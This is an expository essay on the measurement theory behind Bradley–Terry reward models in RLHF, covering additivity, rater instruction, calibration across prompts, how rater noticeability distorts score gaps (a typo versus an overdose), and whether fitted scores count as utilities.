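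A crime index built from paired comparisons also requires someone to decide where zero seriousness lies, because the comparisons measure only differences in seriousness. Kwan, Ip and Kwan (2000), in *Crime Index With Thurstone's Scaling of Crime Severity*, used paired comparisons of 15 types of crime to construct a weighted index for Hong Kong. Thurstone put his zero at vagrancy for convenience, so a thousand cases of vagrancy would add nothing to an index that used his zero.

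### Why agreement doesn't make the gaps add up

Judgments can be highly reliable, meaning that a second set would give similar scores, and still completely fail additivity. Additivity means that the gap in scores from A to B plus the gap from B to C predicts how often A beats C, as the model requires.

Suppose examiners prefer essay A to B, B to C and A to C 75% of the time each. Given the first two percentages, Bradley–Terry requires 90% for A over C. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted model's predictions are about 7 percentage points off for every pair. If we randomly split a very large group of examiners in half and fit the model to each half, the two sets of scores will be almost identical. Reliability will therefore be close to 1, even though the gaps between scores are wrong in both halves.

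Averages can also be reliable when individuals disagree a good deal. Henss, in *A Somewhat Different Perspective on Occupational Prestige Ratings*, reports German surveys from the 1990s in which the prestige ratings of two people correlated at 0.60 on average, while the reliability of the group's ratings was nearly perfect. A standard formula explains how both can be true. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the average of n people has a reliability of

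nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When the average correlation between two people's ratings (r) is 0.60, the average rating from ten people has a reliability of 0.94, and the average from a hundred has a reliability of 0.99. These surveys used ratings, but pooling paired comparisons hides individual differences in the same way.

The choice of method affects the gaps between items more than their order. Drawing on the few studies that compare methods, Trynes concludes that crimes are ranked similarly by paired comparisons, ratings on a fixed scale and magnitude estimation, in which people say how many times worse one crime is than another. For prestige, *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* describes a study in which 1,796 people judged 16 occupations by both ratings and magnitude methods. The two scales were not linearly related. Magnitude methods typically stretch the top of the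 scale compared with ratings or paired comparisons, so two occupations near the top look further apart. Each method can be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability can't show which spacing is right, if either is.

Thurstone insisted on additivity. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, he wrote that "no quantitative description of anything can be called a measurement" unless the distance between any two points agrees, within the margin of error, with the separation found by experiment. His crime data came reasonably close to meeting this condition, which is better evidence for a scale than high reliability would be. A developer who reports only how often raters agree, or how often a reward model picks the response they chose, has not tested for additivity.

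### Who should get the kidney

The closest of these cases to reward modelling is kidney allocation, where researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and passed the scores to an algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm decides who matches with whom. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted public judgment to break ties between solutions that save equally many people.

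The researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient the policy morally ought to consider. From the most common answers they built eight patient profiles, each either 30 or 70 years old, a rare or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should receive a single kidney.

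| Patient | Chosen in | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 94.0% of comparisons | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Everyone in Freedman and colleagues' study judged every pair of profiles, a complete set of comparisons that reward-model datasets lack. The data therefore contain 56 triangles on which to run the product test. The percentages in the table can't replace that test because they give only each profile's total wins.

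The strengths show that the features' effects aren't simply additive. In log-odds, past cancer lowers the strength of a 30-year-old rare drinker by 1.44, but that of a 70-year-old rare drinker by 1.07. A model with one fixed penalty for cancer would not capture this difference.

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means only that people rarely passed over the first patient. Freedman and colleagues warn that it "does not imply" that saving the first is more than four times as important. They also refused to use the scores to weigh two patients against three, since they had never asked about different numbers of patients.

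They then tested how much the gaps between the Bradley–Terry strengths mattered. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients with each profile. When it used the strengths to break ties, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The researchers replaced the strengths with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed.

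The two sets of weights can still disagree. Suppose the algorithm can save either one patient from the top profile and one from the bottom, or two from the second-best. The first option scores higher under the Bradley–Terry strengths (1.003 to 0.472), and the second scores higher under the even weights (1.998 to 1.993). Choices like this evidently had little effect in the simulations. In RLHF with a distance penalty, however, the size of every gap between the reward model's scores matters.

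### How people reason about such cases

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose between two patients in each of three pairs, and explained their choices aloud. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, dependents, time on the waiting list and past crimes.

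Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Four changed an opinion they had given earlier, and six were unsure of their judgments. When the researchers described several strategies, many participants said that assigning weights to features best matched their own, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which add up a fixed weight for each feature, don't describe this reasoning. That is a narrower claim than it may seem, because Bradley–Terry needs only one score per patient and doesn't require the score to be a weighted sum. Some of the participants' rules fit a single score and others don't:

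| What participants did | Can one score per patient represent it? |
|---|---|
| Gave each patient points and compared the totals | Yes |
| Asked only whether a patient had dependents, not how many | Yes |
| Counted dependents only if the patient was young | Yes, but not as a sum of separate features |
| Ignored a small difference in waiting time | Not in general |
| Gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar | Not in general |

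The last two rules depend on which two patients are being compared, so a patient has no fixed total across comparisons. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". Rules of this kind produced Tversky's cycles and the kettle cycle.

Each participant made only three comparisons, on different pairs of patients, so the interviews couldn't show whether anyone would produce such a cycle. People's accounts of their own reasoning may also be inaccurate, and the researchers picked two of the pairs because an earlier study had found that people often changed their answers to them. The interviews are better evidence that people use such rules than of how often the rules decide a case. Still, these participants came up with thresholds, ranked criteria and tie-breakers on their own, and guideline writers use the same devices. A detailed guideline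 would make everyone use the same devices, but it wouldn't make those devices fit a single score.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to judge as a preference model assumes. When raters don't fit a model, researchers usually look for a better model.

The participants learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short stretches of play. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules, the researchers knew what a rater who followed a given model should choose.

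All the models in the study use the logistic formula, but they apply it to different quantities. "Partial return" is the number of points gained during the stretch. "Regret" is how far the play fell short of the best possible decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On one path it spends three moves going the wrong way to collect two coins, and on the other it spends three moves heading straight for the goal. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, so the partial-return model predicts that 88% of choices will favour the first. But the first path leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, so its best possible final score is 40, compared with 44 for the second. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the second.

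Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people's preferences to fit a chosen model. In the first, they displayed the model's quantity, either partial return or regret, next to each path without telling participants to use it. In the second, they trained participants to calculate that quantity and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question. There, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

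| Method | Target model | Participants (method / control) | Did choices fit the target better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes |
| Train, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Train, then judge a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Train, then judge a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
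| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

Developers can't show raters the quantity in practice, because if they already knew every response's score, they wouldn't need raters. They can train raters, but the training was tiring. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then switched to a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return. The regret group also had less room to improve, because the untrained group's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well.

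Rewording the question is the easiest method and had the weakest effects. In a further experiment, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, and the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model, based on the change in the score a player could expect. Choices moved only slightly towards that model but significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. Guideline writers can't assume that a sentence will have the effect its wording suggests.

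Most of these experiments had small samples. The statistical tests compare individual choices, and in the training experiments only ten people made the roughly 500 choices in each group, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence on the results.

The experiments also tested only part of what a reward-model developer would want to know. They changed which quantity people compared, but weren't designed to make people's choices more transitive or less sensitive to other options, or to make the noise in those choices closer to logistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that these particular models make different predictions for sequences of decisions, but that the differences mostly disappear when raters judge single chatbot responses.

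### What instruction changes

One reading of these results is that instruction can make a model true. If raters learn to add up points and choose the higher total, then "raters choose the higher total, with some error" accurately describes what they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour this reading, and say their methods change how people turn their goals into choices but not the goals themselves.

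Their best evidence comes from using a learning algorithm to fit reward functions to the choices, then checking whether a vehicle that followed the fitted function would play the original game nearly perfectly. In most of the experiments, near-perfect play was more common with data from the instructed group than with data from the control group, so the instructed choices carried more usable information about the goal that everyone had learned.

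The other reading is that instruction makes the data reflect the model instead of the person. The experiments can't rule this out because the researchers taught participants their goal, so participants had no views of their own about a coin's worth for the training to override. Participants in the kidney interviews did have their own views. Someone who thinks a two-year difference in waiting time shouldn't count can learn to give it two points, and their choices will then fit a score better but represent their view less accurately.

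Even in the game, choices that fitted a preference model more closely didn't always yield better reward functions. Participants who learned to judge by partial return in the original game made choices that fitted the partial-return model significantly better than the control group's, but the reward functions fitted to those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what can be learned about the rewards from partial-return comparisons.

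The two readings are harder to separate for guideline-based judgments, because the raters are supposed to follow instructions. Suppose the kettle guideline's writer wants data that fit a single score and replaces rules 2 and 3 with a formula. Each response gets one penalty point per word and 150 per factual error, and the lower total wins. A now has 300 points, B has 350 and C has 400, so A beats B, both beat C, and the cycle is gone.

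The new judgments are transitive, and a score describes them correctly, apart from the raters' mistakes, which still need not follow a logistic distribution. But the formula reverses the results of the old rules, under which B beat A and C beat B. If the old threshold was only a rough allowance for miscounted errors, the writer has lost nothing and may have gained a clearer standard. If the writer believed that a single error matters less than 100 extra words, the chatbot is now learning something the writer thinks is false.

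The new data would pass the product test in both of these cases, so the test can't distinguish them. The developer would have to show the guideline's writer the pairs on which the old and new rules give different verdicts, and ask which verdicts the writer endorses.

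## What the fitted score measures

If a reward model gives an answer about descaling a kettle a score of 2 and an answer about income tax a score of 7, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. Raters only compared answers to the same prompt, and the model's predictions for those comparisons depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

Comparisons therefore determine the scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts. The network outputs definite numbers for both prompts, but their levels are a by-product of its design and training, and the comparisons give no evidence about them.

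In theory, the lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect the result of RLHF with a distance penalty. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, so the ideal trained chatbot stays the same. The lack of a fixed zero causes problems when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping the 10,000 highest-scoring responses in a dataset or by blocking any answer that scores below 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score is not a probability that the response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step.

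Raters could link the two sets of scores by comparing responses to different prompts. If they chose a particular tax answer over a particular kettle answer 73% of the time, the tax answer would score 1 higher, and that would align the two sets. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, so raters pick the better one more often. But the comparison also has to make sense. Under the kettle guideline, a 50-word answer about limescale would beat a 400-word answer about tax if both were safe and accurate, and that result would be uninformative.

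### Noise as the unit

The comparisons don't fix a unit of quality either. Suppose each response has a true quality q, and a number s describes how sharply raters see differences in it:

P(A beats B) = σ(s × (q(A) − q(B))).

We can estimate only the product of s and the quality gap from the clicks, which is why the same difference in quality gave a smaller score gap for the medical answers than for the limescale answers earlier. Sun and colleagues note that the raters' ability and the variety of the responses are "always coupled". For example, raters will choose the better response about 78% of the time whether quality gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and s is 2, or the standard deviation is 2 and s is 1.

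More careful raters have a higher s, which stretches the scale of the fitted scores. If better instructions double every gap without changing anyone's opinion of the responses, the effect on the ideal trained chatbot is the same as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 would make the better response about 55 times as likely as its rival, instead of 7 times.

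### A common scale for different prompts

The stretch can also vary from prompt to prompt, because judges are more decisive about some questions than others. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the missing zero and the stretch for search engines, with queries in place of prompts and documents in place of responses.

A language model first judged the documents for each query against one another, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The model then answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it was on the right topic and whether it directly answered the query. The questions were the same for every query. This allowed the researchers to use item response theory, a method for scoring exam candidates who have answered the same questions. They modelled the chance that a document passes a criterion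 as

σ(γ × (τ × score + α − δ)).

Here α shifts all the scores for a query, and τ stretches them. The criterion's difficulty δ and sharpness γ are the same for all queries, which puts the scores for different queries on a common scale.

The stretch varied about threefold, from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. If two documents, one from each of those queries, both have a raw score of 1 and neither query needs a shift, the fitted values for "directly answers the query" give the first document a 54% chance of passing and the second a 91% chance.

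Calibration made the scores much more comparable:

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade | 0.538 | 0.795 |
| Average error in predicting whether a document passes a criterion | 0.371 | 0.017 |

The human grades came from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the benchmark's own labels. The questions they answered were deliberately similar to the five criteria, so some of the agreement comes from that similarity.

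On the new scale, equal scores mean that documents are equally likely to pass the criteria, so whoever writes the criteria decides what makes scores comparable across queries. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, so a bad document that the original comparisons ranked first stays first. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the method for chatbot arenas and for rewards in training, but they tested it only on search.

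Schmidt and colleagues argue that comparisons are useful even to a developer who already has such criteria, because five yes-or-no questions leave many documents tied and comparisons can separate them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, however, that anyone who knows which criteria each response meets can work out which response wins, but can't tell from the winner alone which criteria each response meets.

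### Learning from one comparison per response

A reward model estimates how often one response would beat another by pooling many comparisons, since a single click can't show that frequency. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pairs in which the responses are equally good except that one has an obvious typo, and raters chose the clean response in 980. If the network gives all these pairs the same score gap, its loss on them is lowest when that gap is ln(980/20), or about 3.9, which corresponds to a 98% chance that the clean response is chosen.

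The network's representation of prompt-response pairs determines which ones count as alike. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, the network receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. The score is a smooth function of those numbers, so two texts with nearly the same embedding must get nearly the same score. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character. If their embeddings are nearly the same, their scores will be too, even if every rater noticed that one dose was wrong.

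A chatbot leaderboard needs no such idea of similarity, because it scores each chatbot from its own record. In Sun and colleagues' example, the average chatbot had played 26,000 matches. Against evenly matched opponents whose scores are known, that many matches would give a standard error of about 0.01. But a leaderboard can't score a new chatbot until it has played.

Pooling works better for some differences than others. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a lower bound on how often the fitted scores put two responses in the right order. The bound rises when the true gaps are large and when the comparisons connect the responses well, so that information about one pair carries over to others. In their simulations with 16 items, choosing losing responses that were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good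 left the items poorly connected and accuracy fell, though good connections didn't guarantee accuracy.

The larger the gap, the fewer clicks a developer needs to identify the preferred response. If a response wins 98% of the time, a single click will usually favour it. If it wins 60% of the time, the developer needs about 65 clicks on similar pairs for a 95% chance that the majority favours it.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

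Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when no set of scores matches the raters' choices, training with unlimited data finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice percentages. "Closest" means the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The weights can matter a great deal. With the percentages that failed the product test earlier, the fitted model depends on which pairs the developer collected:

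| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Gap from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 75% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Fit, equal numbers of each pair | 62% | 62% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Fit, ten times as many of A with C | 56% | 56% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Fit, a tenth as many of A with C | 72% | 72% | 87% | 1.9 |

The raters are the same in every row, but the gap from A to C almost quadruples between the third row and the fourth. The score therefore partly measures the developer's choice of pairs.

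The divergence also penalises errors near certainty more heavily than equal errors near 50%. Predicting 90% when the truth is 98% adds four times as much to the divergence as predicting 52% when the truth is 60%. When no set of scores can match every pair, the fitted scores tend to match the lopsided pairs more closely.

In one special case, the score has an exact meaning that involves no rater at all. Suppose a developer builds each pair by drawing the winner from one pool of responses and the loser from another, independently of each other. Write p₊(A) for the chance of drawing A from the winning pool and p₋(A) for the chance of drawing it from the losing pool. The chance that a record shows A beating B is p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

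[p₊(A)/p₋(A)] / [p₊(B)/p₋(B)].

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score

r(A) = ln(p₊(A)/p₋(A)).

A response that is four times as common in the winning pool as in the losing one scores ln 4, or about 1.4. If the winners come from a strong chatbot and the losers from a weak one, as in some automatically built datasets, the score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong chatbot than of the weak one, in phrasing as well as accuracy.

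The special case usually doesn't apply when a rater picks the winner, because which option wins depends on what it was compared with. But Pukdee and colleagues prove a converse, that any choice percentages fitting Bradley–Terry could also have come from two such pools, so even a perfect fit can't show that the scores are anybody's values.

### The typo and the dosage error

Suppose the model fits well, the data are plentiful, and the network represents every difference in the text. A parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and raters see three responses. X gives the right dose in clean prose. Y gives the right dose but has a glaring typo in its first line. Z is as clean as X, but a misplaced decimal point makes the dose ten times too high.

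| Comparison | X wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y (typo) | 98% | 3.9 |
| X against Z (overdose) | 60% | 0.4 |

The gap for the typo is nearly ten times the gap for the overdose. This can happen without any rater thinking that a typo matters more than an overdose. If 20% of raters notice the wrong dose and choose X, and the rest split evenly, X wins 60% of the time, even if everyone who noticed the error thought it was appalling.

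The gap measures how easily raters tell the two responses apart. If the developer hires pharmacists, 96% of whom notice the overdose, X beats Z 98% of the time. The gap then rises from 0.4 to 3.9, even though the overdose is as dangerous as before.

From these two comparisons, the model predicts that raters will choose Z over Y 97% of the time. The true figure would be about 78% if the raters who notice the dose always choose Y and the others choose Z 98% of the time. Even if the developer collects a hundred comparisons of each pair, Z wins 118 times and Y 22 to 24 times, so the answer with the overdose still ranks above the one with the typo. A guideline that puts safety first doesn't prevent this, because most of the raters following it don't notice the danger.

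A chatbot trained on these scores has the same problem. Suppose the starting model writes the three responses equally often, the scores come from the two comparisons in the table, and β is 1. The ideal trained chatbot then gives the overdose about 40% of the time and makes the typo about 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, it almost never makes the typo but still gives the overdose about once in 59 answers.

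### Noticeable differences and important ones

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the German physicist who founded psychophysics, proposed a scale of sensation based on how well people can detect differences. Suppose someone can only just tell a weight of 100 grams from one of 102, and one of 200 grams from one of 204. On the usual account of Fechner's theory, each difference is one step of sensation, although the second is twice as large in grams. These steps are called just noticeable differences, and Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, observes that on the traditional scale they are assumed to be equal by definition.

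By a common convention, a just noticeable difference is one that people judge correctly 75% of the time, which equals a Bradley–Terry gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. The typo changes the score by about three and a half times that amount, and the overdose changes it by just over a third of that amount.

Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that critics who have long accused Fechner of conceptual confusion and faulty mathematics misread him, partly because of his own terminology. A difference in loudness that nobody can hear is arguably no difference in how loud things seem. But even if Fechner was right about sensation, the argument doesn't carry over to the overdose, which can kill a child even if nobody notices it.

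Economists have their own version of the idea. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, studied when choice frequencies yield a utility function u such that

A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

One condition is that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D. Given a rich enough set of options, the frequencies then determine the utility u up to the choice of zero and unit. This makes u cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences are meaningful as well as the order. Debreu's result doesn't assume the logistic curve, so it gives the gaps between scores a firmer basis than Bradley–Terry does.

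Baccelli and Mongin (2016) deny that these utility differences represent differences in how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. The conditions concern only how often people choose each option, so the resulting numbers can't measure strength of preference without a further assumption. They also find it strange to attribute finely graded preferences to people whose choices vary because they have no settled ranking, or because they make mistakes in acting on the one they have.

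In a counterexample from the statistician Leonard Savage, someone wavers between x and y, and between x and z, but never hesitates to choose z over y. Similarly, the rejected novelist's rater wavers between the warm reply and each version of the frank one, but never hesitates between the two frank versions. If choice frequencies measured strength of preference, the small differences between x and y and between x and z would have to add up to a large difference between y and z.

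Baccelli and Mongin are more sympathetic to Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet's 1955 method of asking about differences directly. In their example, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. A developer could similarly ask raters whether correcting the typo or correcting the dose would improve the medical answer more. Raters who would have missed the wrong dose could still answer, because the question mentions it.

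The best defence of the ordinary method is that frequency and importance often go together. Sun and colleagues assume that raters find it harder to choose correctly when two responses are close in true value, which is plausible in many cases. For example, an answer that misses the question entirely is much worse than a good one and easy to spot. In the repeated comparisons described earlier, participants also chose more consistently when they had called a response "much better" rather than "slightly better". Research on the senses offers further support, as Ross (1997) reports that across many kinds of sensation, people discriminate more finely where apparent magnitude grows faster with the stimulus, provided the context stays the same.

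The defence fails when a serious flaw takes expertise or patience to find, or when a trivial one is obvious. A developer can check for this by planting errors of known severity in otherwise good responses and counting how often raters catch them.

The defence is weaker still when raters follow a detailed guideline. Someone choosing by taste may hesitate over small differences and not over large ones, so the choice frequencies would partly reflect how much each difference matters. The kettle guideline ranks avoiding poisonous steps first and length last. A rater who applies it perfectly chooses A over D every time because D would release chlorine gas, and chooses B over A every time because B is 100 words shorter. If the rater errs in 5% of each kind of comparison, both score gaps are 2.9, so the scores give the two differences equal weight.

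## Whether the fitted score is a utility

Sun and colleagues describe a response's latent score as its true utility, and economists also use "utility" for the corresponding quantity in the same formula. But the word has several meanings, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning of "utility" | Evidence it needs | Do paired comparisons supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction: how good something feels | Reports or other signs of how people feel | No |
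| Order: a number that is higher for whatever ranks higher | Consistent choices between pairs | Yes, if the choices contain no cycles |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern index: a number whose average ranks gambles | Choices between gambles | No |
| Welfare: how well off something makes people | An account of what is good for people, and a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss | No |

Scores are an ordinal utility if they assign higher numbers to higher-ranked items in a consistent ranking. Only the order matters, so scores of 0, 1 and 3 represent the same utility as 0, 1 and 1,000. The ranking need not reflect the rater's own preferences, because a rater who follows a guideline ranks items by the guideline.

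In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed weighing pleasures and pains on a single scale, an idea that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, counts among the forerunners of modern utility theory. A click can't measure this kind of utility, because a rater can enjoy a long answer more and still click on the brief one. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a system trained to maximise reward reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The system and the utilitarian both maximise a number, but that doesn't make the reward a measure of pleasure, and RLHF doesn't involve asking raters how they feel.

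A researcher who uses choices to measure feelings needs other evidence to check them against. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an attempt by Ren and colleagues to measure the "experienced utility" of language models. The correlation between the models' retrospective comparisons and their self-reports averaged 0.47 across 42 models, but even a perfect correlation would not show whether the models feel anything.

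Raters' clicks are even less directly related to welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define welfare preferences as a person's preferences about outcomes that affect their own welfare. A rater who judges an answer to a stranger's question isn't expressing a preference of this kind. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared language models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, but Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their experiments measured welfare.

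When some users have stronger preferences than others, the fitted score can also rank responses differently from their average utility. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer one response and the rest strongly prefer the other. Suppose the first response is worth 1 point more than the second to the majority and 10 points less to the minority. On average it is worth 2.3 points less, but if each user's choices follow Bradley–Terry, it wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Aouad and colleagues prove that in a standard case the fit gives less weight to users with stronger preferences, whose choices are more consistent.

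The paper's own method counts only whether the scores put each pair in the right order. It recovers the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric, which they aren't in the example. In simulations with personas modelled on real users, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

### Scores and gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that usually justifies maximising an average. It concerns preferences between gambles, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists its four conditions:

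- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the rankings contain no cycles.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if they rank every gamble by its average utility under some utility function. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences in this way differ only in their zero and unit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) calls this difference a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

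Suppose the worst response has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of a middling response is then the chance of getting the best response, with the worst otherwise, that would be exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. If that chance is two-thirds, the middling response has a utility of two-thirds.

If a reward model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best averages 1.5, which is more than the middling response's 1. If the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5, the same gamble averages 0.75, which is less. Both sets of scores rank the responses in the same order, but they imply that a gamble between the worst and the best is as good as the middling response at different chances of getting the best, one-third for the first set and two-thirds for the second.

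Raters' clicks can distinguish the two sets of scores, because under Bradley–Terry the best response beats the middling one 88% of the time with the first set and 62% with the second. But those percentages measure how consistently raters pick the better response, not what risks they would accept, because nobody asked them about gambles. If the scores in the earlier medicine example were a von Neumann–Morgenstern index, an overdose for certain would be as good as a 90% chance of a perfect answer and a 10% chance of one with a typo.

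Lambert says that RLHF "leans on" the theorem to justify a scalar reward, and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly says that the theorem gives designers "license" in theory to build such reward functions, but on assumptions that RLHF challenges. Even if every rater met all four conditions, and so had a von Neumann–Morgenstern index, the problem with gambles would remain, because comparisons between single responses wouldn't reveal that index.

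Guidelines are particularly hard to reconcile with continuity, which, as *Sparks of Rationality* notes, rules out lexicographic preferences. A single number can express a veto in choices between responses, but not in choices between gambles. The earlier formula for the simplified kettle rules deducted one point per word and 100,000 points for a dangerous step. A safe answer of 200 words scores −200. A chatbot that writes 199 words and includes the dangerous step once in 200,000 answers averages −199.5, so maximising the average would mean accepting that risk of chlorine gas to save one word. A larger deduction would lower the acceptable risk, but never to zero. The guideline's writer might well accept some tiny risk, but the rules don't specify how much.

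### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues would reply that a developer doesn't need any of this, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. On this view, even Bradley–Terry is optional. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from each response alone, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score.

When a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest scorer, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the starting model writes the worst, middling and best responses equally often, and the developer samples four. The developer will keep the best response 80% of the time, the middling one 19% and the worst 1%, whether the scores are 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.5.

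We can also use the order to settle some choices between whole chatbots. If one chatbot is at least as likely as another to reach every level of quality, its average score is at least as high under any scoring that preserves the order. Sampling four responses improves on the starting model in this way. The even gamble has no such advantage over the middling response, because it is more likely to give the best response but also the worst.

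The argument fails for RLHF with a distance penalty. There, the ideal probability of each response is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where π_ref is its probability under the starting model, so the gaps matter as well as the order. With the same starting model and β at 1, the ideal trained chatbot writes the three responses this often:

| Scores | Worst | Middling | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 3 | 4% | 11% | 84% |
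| 0, 1 and 1.5 | 12% | 33% | 55% |

The difference matters less as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the ideal chatbot writes the best response more than 99% of the time with either set of scores. An unknown unit is also harmless, since changing β can compensate for it. Aouad and colleagues rely on this when they estimate utilities only up to a common factor, which is enough to determine the family of chatbots that different values of β would produce. But no choice of β turns gaps of 1 and 2 into gaps of 1 and 0.5.

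Even with a small β, training may not reach the ideal for every prompt, because one network answers them all and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Someone choosing between two versions of a chatbot may therefore face the gamble in another form. Suppose one version gives a middling answer to every prompt, and the other gives the best answer to half and the worst to the rest. Each wins half the comparisons, so the choice depends entirely on how much the wins and losses matter.

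Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred chatbot from those that training can produce. In their example, one chatbot avoids a serious medical error, worth 100 units, and the other gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second chatbot wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better overall. The proof assumes that each comparison records only which response is better. Win rates from noisy raters also indicate how much better it is, but Whitfill and Slocum object that raters may catch an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

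### Asking how much it matters

One remedy is to ask raters about gambles. A developer could ask a rater to compare a chatbot that always gives the middling answer with one that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst otherwise, then vary the percentage until the rater has no preference. This would be slow, and people may be poor at judging small risks, but using an average score requires this kind of evidence.

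Whitfill and Slocum instead collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of responses by asking five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labelers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than picking the better response. In one high-value pair (6.34), a good answer about data structures replaced a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error message. A low-value pair (0.13) had two accurate answers about the nuclear family that differed mainly in style.

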